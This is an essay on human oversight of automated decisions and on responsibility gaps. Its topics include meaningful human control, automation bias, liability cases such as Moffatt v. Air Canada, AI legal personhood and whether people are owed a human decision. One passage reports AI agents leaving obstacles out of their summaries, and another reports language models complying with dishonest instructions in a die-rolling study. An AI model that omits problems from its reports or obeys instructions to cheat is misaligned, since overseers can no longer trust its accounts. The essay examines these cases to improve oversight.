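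Human review also affects who gets blamed. An agency can praise its software for being more objective than people and, when something goes wrong, point out that a person made the final decision. That person is often a junior official who chose neither the software nor its purpose.

Green would replace this kind of oversight with a process that starts before an agency uses the system. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that the proposed reviewers improve the results. The public would then have to approve the plan.

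Walter (2023) accepts much of the criticism but concludes more narrowly that institutions should use human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm. The Parliament Magazine similarly argues for testing, since oversight works in some applications and fails in others. This is close to Green's position, and the bail study supports it. A rule that forbade overrides would have improved the decisions of most judges and worsened those of the best six.

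Green also says that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should fix it or stop using it. That is too strict when people override the algorithm because of information it cannot be given. A surgeon may decline a liver after seeing its condition, and would still need to inspect it even if the software ranked patients better.

Green's process also depends on honest officials. The Australian Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a proposal that did not mention averaging. Public review might have exposed this, but only if the department had described the method accurately. Average accuracy can also understate the value of a person who can stop a system, because rare failures such as Knight Capital's may never occur during a test.

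### Meaningful human control

If a signature is not enough, we need some account of what control requires. "Meaningful human control" became a common demand in debates about autonomous weapons, though Green notes that there is no agreement on what it means. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential definition in 2018. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking**: the whole system, including its users and operators, responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
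- **Tracing**: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires someone to approve each case. A thermostat tracks its owner's reasons for wanting a warm room, even though nobody approves each time it turns on the heating. A person can also approve every case without the system meeting either condition, as when a doctor signs 50 refusals in ten seconds, too fast to respond to anything about the patients.

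A transplant surgeon who may only accept or decline a liver has real control over one question, whether this liver is good enough for this patient. The surgeon understands the organ's condition and the patient's health that day, and decides based on both. The surgeon may also know that a younger patient on the same ward would gain more from the liver, but cannot act on this reason, because declining the liver would not send it to that patient.

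Control over the ranking therefore has to come from the people who design and monitor the formula. The scheme was tracking their reasons when they set the factor for being in hospital to zero in 2023. It had failed to track them when a tumour could move a patient down the list, because nobody had intended that. Tracing was also weak during the September 2019 software fault, because apparently nobody understood what the change that caused it would do.

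The five-year limit is a harder case because the developers chose it knowingly, and a patient group had warned them about its effect on younger people. The formula may well track its designers' reasons, but the definition gives no way to judge whether those reasons are good enough. Tracking is also ambiguous when doctors, committees and patients have different reasons, because someone has to decide whose reasons count.

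### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to look at the case, but time alone does not prevent automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each diagnosis and still did much worse when the advice was wrong.

Reviewers also need information that does not come from the machine. The most accurate bail judges used relevant facts that the machine's score left out. But the other judges had the same reports and used them badly, so an institution has to find out which extra facts are worth considering. It could also ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the recommendation, which takes longer but shows whether they are contributing anything.

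Reviewers have to be free to depart from the recommendation in practice as well as on paper. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. Staff who have a target for agreeing with the software, as STAT reported at UnitedHealth, have even less freedom.

Requiring reviewers to override a set number of decisions could add errors, although some official guidance treats frequent overrides as a sign that a reviewer is really deciding. If a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the reviewer has to override 50, at least 30 of those overrides must be wrong. Even a reviewer who corrected all 20 errors would introduce 30 new ones.

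Few reviewers learn whether their overrides were right, and the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for this feedback. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. Experience alone can mislead them. For example, a judge hears about people who commit crimes on bail but never learns which of the people in jail would have committed no crimes if released. An institution can partly correct for this by adding test cases whose answers it knows, or by comparing judges who receive similar cases, as Angelova and colleagues did.

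A person who supervises an AI agent on a long task often sees only the agent's summary, which makes it harder to know what happened. When OpenAI introduced its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models in November 2026, it reported that in two tests they failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than an earlier model had. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, substantially reduced these omissions.

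Suppose an AI agent that buys a hospital's supplies cannot open a supplier's safety certificate, and places the order without mentioning it. A manager with full authority to cancel the order could read the agent's summary carefully and still approve the order. The hospital would do better to have its file system record which documents the agent opened, and to show the manager that record next to the summary.

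## Who answers when a machine's decision does harm?

A person who harms someone through a bad decision usually has to explain it, take the blame and pay for the damage. When a machine makes the decision, these duties can fall on different people or on nobody. A company may have to pay although none of its staff did anything wrong, and an employee who had little control over the machine may get the blame. Philosophers disagree about whether learning systems cause harm for which nobody is to blame. Courts have mostly dealt with compensation and tended to hold the organisation that used the system liable.

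### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary machines. People who follow a machine's operating manual answer for the results, because the manual has told them what the machine will do. If a candle explodes, the manufacturer answers, because nobody expects that of a candle. In both cases responsibility goes with control. Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over a machine that keeps learning while people use it:

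1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control over it.
2. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can foresee or control everything it does.
3. So neither of them is responsible for some of the harm it does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn traffic patterns by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waits will get shorter, but it cannot predict which passengers will have a long wait. It cannot remove the mistakes either, because the lifts learn by making them.

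Appointing someone to check every decision is not always possible. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. A clinic with a pathologist to check the results would not need the program.

Matthias concentrates on the people involved, while Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that the machine cannot be held responsible in their place. The paper's example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Blaming the people behind it seems unfair, because its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and its commander sent it out but did not choose this one. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but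 are too young to answer for what they do. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

### Do people really lack control and foresight?

Most of the systems in transplantation, courts and lending do not learn during use. The UK's liver score and the Robodebt formula stayed the same until somebody changed them, so Matthias's argument does not apply to them. A language model's weights also normally stay fixed between releases. Its behaviour is still hard to predict, especially when it works as an AI agent and reads new material at every step, so a similar argument might apply.

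How much people can foresee also depends on how specific the prediction must be. A lender does not know which reliable applicants its software will refuse, but it can estimate how many. Matthias considers this reply and answers that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts working almost perfectly, is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but people are often responsible for a risk without knowing whom it will hurt. A haulage firm that never checks its brakes is to blame for the resulting crash, even if it could not have predicted the victim or the day.

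The haulage firm was careless, but responsibility is harder to assign when everyone took reasonable care and had good grounds to expect the system to do more good than harm. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI tool with a better record than his classifies it as benign. Without the tool, he would have trusted his own judgement, but he has disagreed with it before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

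Lang and colleagues reject two replies that some philosophers would give. The first is that the radiologist did nothing wrong if using the tool was accepted medical practice, which they think assumes that accepted practice is morally good enough. The second traces the death to his choice to rely on the tool, which they think ignores everyone else who contributed. The first reply seems stronger than they allow, because few people would blame a doctor if a well-tested drug he prescribed caused a rare allergic reaction. But it only shows that the radiologist is not to blame. The family may still want to know why the tool was wrong, and he cannot tell them.

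Whether a machine could deserve blame depends on whether it can be a moral agent, which is disputed. Deleting a harmful model does not show that it deserved blame, since engineers might also scrap a faulty lift to prevent further harm.

### Accepting responsibility without being to blame

Some philosophers accept that nobody may be to blame and propose that people take responsibility anyway. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does, which they call a "blank check". A hospital's chief executive might sign a similar pledge for its diagnostic software. Victims would then know whom to approach, and the executive would have a strong reason to ask questions before buying the software. But signing cannot make someone guilty of harm they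 could not have prevented, and an institution might pay someone to sign.

Lang and colleagues would divide responsibility for a medical tool among those involved. Software developers would take responsibility for anticipating the tool's errors and stopping them from happening again. Hospitals and their staff would explain its advice to patients and make amends for harm. According to Lang and colleagues, nobody would deserve blame for declining this responsibility, but declining would still be wrong because everyone involved chose to use a tool that they knew nobody could fully understand. The division fits what each group can do, except that a hospital cannot explain a tool if its developer will not disclose how it works. The hospital would therefore need to obtain that information when it buys the tool.

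In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that the problem is too many responsible people, not too few. He starts with a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to say the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an account of what he did regardless of fault, because he caused the kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against.

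The same reasoning applies to a self-driving car. Suppose an engineer's software speeds the car up when it detects a gap in fog, and the owner has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet roads. The car crashes, though neither factor alone would have caused it to. Kiener holds that the engineer and the owner must each answer for the whole crash, since adding a second person does not halve the first person's duty to explain. The same goes for testers, regulators and anyone else who contributed and had a duty to prevent such accidents.

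Kiener avoids the gap by taking responsibility to mean owing an explanation, whereas Matthias takes it to mean deserving blame, so both could be right about the same crash. Many people may owe a grieving family an explanation, but that can be little help if each of them describes one component and refers the family to someone else.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard denies that technology creates such a gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new kinds of technology. This argument is convincing for the duties to explain and repair harm, which institutions can assign to whomever they like. They have less freedom to assign blame, because whether someone was careless does not depend on who has the job of answering complaints.

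### When people want someone to punish

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates the wish for compensation from the wish for punishment. Insurance can compensate a robot's victims, and so can strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault. Danaher cites evidence that people in all known societies punish wrongdoers, sometimes to their own detriment, and tend to match the punishment to the wrongdoer's blame. But punishment is harder to arrange than compensation, because criminal guilt usually requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. If a robot does something its makers could not have expected, neither they nor the robot meets that requirement.

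A retributivist, who thinks people should suffer punishment because they deserve it, could reply that there is no gap, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it. Danaher accepts this but worries about what people will do if their wish to punish goes unsatisfied. They may find a scapegoat, or lose trust in courts that refuse to convict anyone.

One proposal is to treat a company's senior managers like military commanders, who can be guilty of their troops' crimes. Danaher cites Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed for his troops' atrocities in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the atrocities. A rule that strict would punish some managers who do not deserve it, while a milder one would leave some harm unpunished.

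People may also blame the machine. In two experiments on bail decisions, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) found that participants blamed an AI system about as much as a person who did the same task. This suggests that the wish to blame may be easier to satisfy than Danaher fears. But it also gives companies an opportunity to deflect blame from themselves, which Danaher warns they could do by giving robots human features.

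In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails someone, and a machine can spare people from making them. A surgeon who doesn't have to choose between two dying patients may well be better off. In organ allocation, though, the committee that writes the rule has already made the tragic choice and should still have to defend it.

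### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about Elish's work, quotes her as writing that the moral crumple zone instead protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

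Her examples include the 2009 crash of an Air France flight. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves. They made serious mistakes, but they also had little practice for that situation because the autopilot normally did the flying.

The column applies the idea to the safety driver of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. They also found that the software had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash but had not correctly predicted her path, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore all the criminal blame for a failure to which Uber had contributed,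 but she was also at fault, so this was not a simple case of scapegoating.

Doctors can be blamed for a mistake whether they follow a tool or overrule it. Lang and colleagues' radiologist followed the tool when it was wrong, so people could blame him for not thinking for himself. If he had overruled it and been wrong, they could have blamed him for ignoring the more accurate system.

### Cheating without giving the order

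People sometimes prefer not to know what a machine will do, though the argument for a responsibility gap treats their lack of foresight as involuntary. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested for this preference with a task in which people rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. If each point were worth a cent, ten honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and ten false sixes would earn 60.

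Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and instructed it by either writing a rule for each number, choosing the examples it would learn from, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit. These machines were simple programs, not language models.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | About 95% |
| By writing rules for the machine | About 75% |
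| By choosing its training examples | About 50% |
| By setting its goal | 12% to 16% |

Writing a rule that reports a six when the die shows a one is plainly telling the machine to lie. Someone using the dial can collect the same money by asking only for profit. The machine then misreports the roll because that earns more, and the person can tell themselves that they never told it to lie.

The stakes were small, and some people may have treated the dial as part of a game. But managers often give people and machines goals like this. A bank that tells an AI agent to recover 20% more debt, without saying which methods are off limits, may profit from threats that nobody at the bank ordered, and its managers could truthfully say they had not foreseen them. Lang and colleagues mention the philosopher Holly Smith's term "benighting act", which means an act that culpably leaves someone ignorant.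 Setting a profitable goal and avoiding questions about how the machine meets it would be a good example, and the bank's lack of foresight would then be a reason to blame it rather than excuse it.

In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human assistants or for language models, including GPT-4. They did not always ask the models to cheat more often than the humans, but the models were far more likely to obey fully dishonest instructions. Explicitly forbidding the specific kind of cheating reduced it but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often, but a company that replaces staff with software still loses employees who might have refused.

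### Why the organisation usually pays

In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount for bereaved travellers afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether the information comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It reached this decision without details of how the chatbot worked, which the airline had not provided.

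The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. The airline chose the chatbot, benefited from it and could have checked its answers. Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website was less reliable than another. An organisation can also insure against errors or spread their cost across its customers, and victims can usually find the organisation more easily than they can find the programmer.

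Suppliers may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the maker of recruitment software that he said had discriminated against him and others. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that it acted on their behalf. The judge warned that treating software differently from human decision-makers could gut anti-discrimination law. The ruling did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

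Sometimes a case depends on what a machine's owner knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the Quoine trading platform. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer of B2C2's trading software had known, because a program that follows fixed rules has no knowledge. It ruled against Quoine. This test would be much harder to apply to a language model, since its programmers did not write the rule that led to a particular trade.

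The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will give victims of faulty software a stronger claim against the manufacturer. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, so a victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely, the court can presume part of what the victim would otherwise have to prove. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by later updates under their control.

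The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a wrongly refused loan or discrimination. Manufacturers can generally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. Some of the harms that worry Matthias could therefore go uncompensated.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who loses money through a bank's faulty model therefore has to rely mainly on data protection rules and national law, which varies by country.

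### Should an AI system be a legal person?

A legal person can own property, make contracts and be a party in court. Companies are legal persons, so legal personhood does not require consciousness or moral agency. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and an expert group advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that the status was unnecessary. Idaho and Utah have banned legal personhood for AI.

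Supporters point out that a victim could sue the AI system itself instead of working out which of several developers and users was at fault. The law could require the system to hold insurance or a fund for damages. This would be most useful if an AI agent ran a business and nobody could trace its owner. Some scholars also argue that advanced AI systems with property and contracts would have something to lose, and so a reason to cooperate with people.

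An AI system with legal personhood would still need money to compensate the people it harmed. Suppose a bank sets up its trading agent as a legal person with £1 million, and the agent causes losses of £5 million. If the bank's liability ends there, the victims lose £4 million while the bank keeps its earlier profits. Air Canada's argument suggests that the companies keenest to use the new status would be those trying to avoid liability. Companies can also limit their owners' liability, but courts can fine or disqualify human directors, which gives directors a reason to be careful. A compulsory insurance scheme could provide a single source of compensation without making the software a person.

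### A death after a scoring error

In an invented case, a transplant service in England ranks liver patients with a statistical predictor that uses their blood results. A low sodium level is a sign of danger, but if the result is missing, the software fills in a normal value. One patient's result arrives late, so she is ranked ninth when she should be first. A surgeon accepts a liver for someone else, who survives. The patient whose result was late dies two weeks later.

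| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee** | About 3% of records lacked a result, but not what the software did about it | Whether to launch the score, and what tests to require |
| **Statisticians** | Low sodium predicts death, and they had used only complete records | Their instructions, which did not mention missing results |
| **Software team** | The program filled in normal values, but not how much sodium mattered | The program, which could have stopped and asked for the result |
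| **Hospital** | Its laboratory was often late, but not that this affected the ranking | The patient's record |
| **Surgeon** | The condition of the liver and of the patient named on the offer | Only whether to accept the liver for that patient |

Under Matthias's argument, there is no responsibility gap here. The software did not learn in use, and a programmer wrote the line that filled in normal values. Anyone who knew what both the statisticians and the software team knew could also have foreseen the error. The two teams were probably careless not to ask each other, and the committee was careless not to ask what happened to the 3%.

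Kiener would have everyone involved answer to the family except perhaps the surgeon, who helped cause the outcome but whose duty was to a different patient. Under the scheme Lang and colleagues designed for opaque AI, the statisticians and programmers would fix the error, and the hospital would explain the death and make amends. If the service's chief executive had accepted responsibility in advance for whatever the system did, as Champagne and Tonkens describe, the family could turn to that person first. Danaher would expect the family to want someone punished, though carelessness on this scale would probably not justify criminal punishment. Elish would worry that an inquiry would blame the hospital clerk who had not followed up with the laboratory.

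The committee's share of the responsibility is hard to divide among its members. Suppose the committee has three members and will launch the score only if the score is both accurate and safe to use with incomplete records.

| | Accurate? | Safe with incomplete records? | Should it launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

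If the members vote on the two questions separately, the score passes both votes and goes ahead, although two of the three think it should not. B and C can say they were against it, and A can say that one vote could not have decided it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that a procedure of this kind can avoid both gaps and fragmented responsibility only if one member decides everything. A committee can reduce the problem by recording each member's reasons and holding a final vote on the launch itself.

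Suppose the predictor is a neural network that retrains itself every month. Doctors order fewer tests for healthier patients, so the network learns to treat a missing result as a sign of good health. Nobody wrote that rule, which brings the case closer to Matthias's. But statisticians know that missing data can mislead a model, and they could have deleted a result from a test record to see whether the ranking changed. They would be free of blame only if they had run such tests and still missed the error, and even then they would owe the family an explanation.

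Compensation, however, depends on whether the patient would have lived, and English courts generally require a claimant to show that this was more likely than not. If there was a 60% chance that a surgeon would have accepted the liver for her, and a 90% chance that she would then have survived, her overall chance was 54% and the claim could succeed. If the chance of acceptance was 50%, her overall chance was 45%, and her family would probably get nothing for her death, even though the error was the same. The family would also have to discover the error first, and nobody tells the family of the patient in ninth place how the software ranked her.

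## Is a human decision owed even when the machine is more accurate?

Some philosophers think that institutions owe people a human decision about matters such as health and liberty, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. This moral claim goes further than most legal rights to human review. Opponents reply that the people harmed by the extra mistakes have a complaint too. The answer depends largely on the kind of decision, because "more accurate" has a clear meaning for a loan but hardly any for a prison sentence.

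### Someone who understands what is at stake

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a decision can wrong the person it is about even if it is correct. The argument concerns people in particular roles, such as a judge facing a defendant or a doctor treating a patient. It relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which everyone is entitled to simply as a human moral agent. In outline:

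1. Judges and doctors owe recognition respect to the people whose cases they decide.
2. If a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight", which means appreciating what the decision means for that person and taking responsibility for it.
3. Only a moral agent who shares human vulnerability can do this.
4. AI systems have no emotions or self-awareness, and do not share that vulnerability.
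5. So a judge or doctor who hands such a decision to an AI system fails to respect the person, even if the result is right.

Susienka is mainly thinking of statistical predictors and language models, and less of programs that follow written rules.

The second premise is the most important one. Most people would probably rather hear a life sentence from a judge who finds it hard to pass. But the respect may not have to come from whoever made the decision. A doctor can respectfully give a patient a diagnosis that software made. Human decision-makers can also fail to show respect, like the Cigna doctors who signed refusals in batches. Susienka could say that those doctors neglected their duty, which seems right. But then patients are owed an attentive decision, and employing a human makes one possible without guaranteeing it.

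Susienka also objects to decisions based on a person's postcode or parents, calling the result "a report about people like me". Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, had already answered a similar objection by arguing that software can take individual facts into account and that people generalise too.

Huq does see a difference when the decision is about blame, and adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that it is blue now, while a friend walking past looks at it and believes it is blue. If the screen was another colour, the owner was unlucky, but the friend may have poor eyesight. Only the friend's belief depends on the screen's actual colour. If a court convicted people because nine in ten people like them were guilty, it would convict them whatever they had done, and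 they would have less reason to obey the law. This is a strong objection to using statistics to establish guilt, but it does not apply to predicting repayment or survival.

### A hearing and a chance of mercy

Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she could not get federal housing assistance. Nobody found the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it.

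Taylor needed a hearing to get the right answer, but people may also value a hearing for its own sake, because they want to explain themselves to whoever has power over them. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right, modelled on due process, to contest AI decisions. Such a right would not require a person to make the original decision.

Huq doubts that hearings help as much as Taylor's story suggests. Whether someone appeals probably depends more on wealth and education than on the strength of their case, and a reviewer cannot easily tell true stories from false ones. Some rules also have a fixed list of relevant facts, so nothing else the person says can matter. Huq would rather improve the software for everyone than correct one case at a time. But an institution can do both, and it can learn from complaints like Taylor's that the software needs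 improving.

A defendant may also accept that a sentence is correct and still hope for mercy. Huq objects, correctly, that nobody has a right to mercy because it is discretionary. But a job applicant has no right to the job either, and can still complain if nobody read the application. A defendant might similarly have a claim to a judge who is capable of mercy. A program could shorten sentences by lottery, or by a rule that favors anyone who cares for a sick parent, but neither would be mercy because neither involves discretion.

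Mercy can also be unfair. If judges respond to remorse, as they seemed to in the war crimes experiment, defendants who are bad at expressing it may get less mercy than they deserve.

### What people lose when they stop deciding

Berber (2023), in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, describes a dilemma between a world with less evil and one in which people remain moral agents. Moral decisions are stressful and can lead to guilt, so people have a motive to leave them to software. A doctor or banker can then say that the system was better at the task, while its engineers and the legislators who allowed it can say that they acted in the general interest. Berber fears that people would become "mere moral patients" if this became normal, but does not think we have to choose one side completely.

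Susienka thinks people who hand over such decisions also degrade their own dignity, and worries about the political effects. The philosopher John Dewey held that democracy needs citizens who feel responsible for their society. A judge who has to sentence people under a harsh law may come to doubt it, but a program that only predicts judges' decisions will not.

This is a weak reason to keep a worse decision-maker in a particular case. A patient who would die from a doctor's mistake could fairly object to being used to exercise the doctor's conscience. The argument is stronger for whole societies, because if judges stopped passing sentences, fewer people would see what the law does to defendants and be in a position to object. But people can hand over individual cases without giving up every moral choice. The committees behind the UK's liver scheme, for example, still have to decide who should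 come first.

### The people a worse decision-maker harms

Suppose officials get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and software would get 50 wrong, including 30 that the officials also got wrong. Switching to software would spare 70 people from an error and introduce errors for 20 others.

Those 20 people can complain that an official would have got their cases right, but nobody knew beforehand who they would be, and none of them was entitled to whichever decision-maker happened to be right about them. If all 1,000 people had to choose before they knew anything about their own cases, the software would cut each person's risk of an error from 10% to 5%. Some might still choose the officials because they valued a hearing more than the lower risk, which would be reasonable if an error meant a delayed loan but much less reasonable if it meant death.

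Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to human decisions, which had a far lower hit rate. Residents whose bad pipes stayed in the ground as a result had grounds for complaint, even if most of their neighbours supported the change.

Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) say in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* that AI should not allocate livers if it is less accurate or consistent than people. In a blog post with the same title, Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues add that if AI is more accurate or consistent, deciding without it may be wrong.

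Human decisions also depend on who makes them. Until 2005, US federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm. The Supreme Court then made the guidelines advisory. A study by Crystal Yang, cited by Huq, found that differences between judges doubled, so a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive six months more. Some studies also found wider racial gaps. Differences between judges do not prove that the guidelines were better, because a formula can be consistently too harsh. But it is hard to see how a defendant could be owed a longer sentence because of which judge heard the case.

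Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise arguments for automation that start from human flaws. They think decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They are right that a judge's prejudice does not show that a program is good. But if tests have shown that the program makes fewer errors, critics have to explain what the tests left out.

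Software can also make an institution's values easier to debate, because someone has to state them before a program can apply them, as the dispute over the liver score's five-year limit showed. But this is an argument for written rules, which people can also follow. It does not support using a secret formula such as COMPAS, or a neural network whose weights nobody can read as a rule.

### Huq's alternative to a human decision

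Huq argues against a general right to a human decision, although Susienka cites Huq as a supporter of one. Huq tentatively proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" made by a tool that does not rely on flawed data and meets the usual performance standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets this more broadly, as a right to better decisions from either humans or machines.

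Huq also questions whether a human decision is more dignified. A welfare claimant may have to describe personal failings to a stranger who judges them in a hurry, perhaps with obvious dislike. An impersonal program might be less humiliating. Susienka accepts that people mistreated by biased courts may prefer AI, and would not stop them from choosing it. A court could offer defendants that choice, but a transplant service could not offer it to each patient because all patients must be on the same list.

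Huq would still keep machines away from decisions with an ethical element. This exception is broad, since choosing who gets a liver is plainly an ethical decision. Huq's view allows software to rank patients only if people have already settled the ethical questions and the software just makes predictions.

### A waiting list, a sentence and a small loan

The case for the more accurate decision-maker is strongest for a waiting list. A surgeon who knows one patient well can appreciate what a liver would mean to that patient, but hundreds of others the surgeon has never met have just as much to lose. If the choice depended on personal recognition, it would favour patients the surgeon knew. In NHS Blood and Transplant's simulation, the benefit score roughly halved deaths and removals from the list, though national sharing of livers may explain much of that. If better ranking saved even a few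 patients, it would be hard to justify letting them die so that a person could bear responsibility for the choice.

In sentencing, the assumption that the machine is more accurate is doubtful, because nobody can check what sentence a defendant deserved the way a lender can check whether a borrower repaid. A program might predict new arrests better than judges do, but a sentence is also a punishment for a past crime. If accuracy is instead measured by agreement with experienced judges, human judgement is still the standard. Susienka's point that people hold one another responsible as part of a relationship also fits sentencing best, because a court condemns the offender, and condemnation seems empty from a program that could not be guilty of anything. This does not justify unlimited discretion for judges. A published rule could set a narrow range of sentences and require a judge who departs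 from it to explain why.

Suppose a lender uses a statistical predictor to refuse someone a £300 loan for a washing machine. The lender does not have a doctor's duty of care, the applicant can try elsewhere, and paying someone to review the application might cost more than the loan would earn. The applicant has a claim to accurate data and the true reason for the refusal, but the lender can provide both without a human decision. If every lender used the same score, one error could shut the applicant out of credit, and the case for a human decision would be stronger.

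### Making the rule, deciding the case and explaining the result

Huq thinks that software designers build reasons into their software before it affects anyone. Lazarus (2026), in *AI in organ transplantation should assist, not decide*, wants organ allocation to stay accountable to people. A committee could meet that demand by publishing its rule and answering for the results, without choosing each recipient. But a committee that works this way cannot respond to a fact about a patient that it did not foresee.

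A person can sign a ruling without really deciding the case. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have generative AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence. A human referee would sign or revise each draft, and a ruling would take five minutes instead of three hours. The department would investigate any revisions, which could help it improve the software but would also give a busy referee a reason to sign drafts unchanged. Five minutes is too short to read most hearing transcripts, so the referee would do little to decide many of the cases.

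Susienka thinks that someone who merely reports an AI system's output does not bear the moral weight of the decision. That seems right about responsibility, but a doctor can still recognise what it means to a patient that the liver went to someone else. The doctor also needs to know how the ranking works and be able to correct a mistaken record. Sarah Meredith's doctors knew little about the liver score, so they could not explain her place on the list.

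In organ allocation, a person needs to make the rule and explain the result. In sentencing, a person should also decide the case. For a loan to buy a washing machine, it is probably enough that the applicant can reach a person if the reason given for the decision looks wrong.

### What people say

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues surveyed British adults online in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and analysed 172 responses. About 69% found AI acceptable for allocating livers, compared with 84% for medicine in general, and 87% wanted a transplant committee to be able to override it. Most expected AI to be more consistent (89%) and less biased (82%) than people. But 73% thought it less likely to consider the nuances of a case, and 62% thought it would dehumanise healthcare.

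Participants also divided 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker, giving the most to accuracy and the least to empathy. This is some evidence that people don't mainly want a decision-maker who feels for them, although the participants were imagining a policy rather than waiting for a liver themselves. The researchers deliberately asked about AI without mentioning a human alternative, which may have made the answers more favourable to AI.

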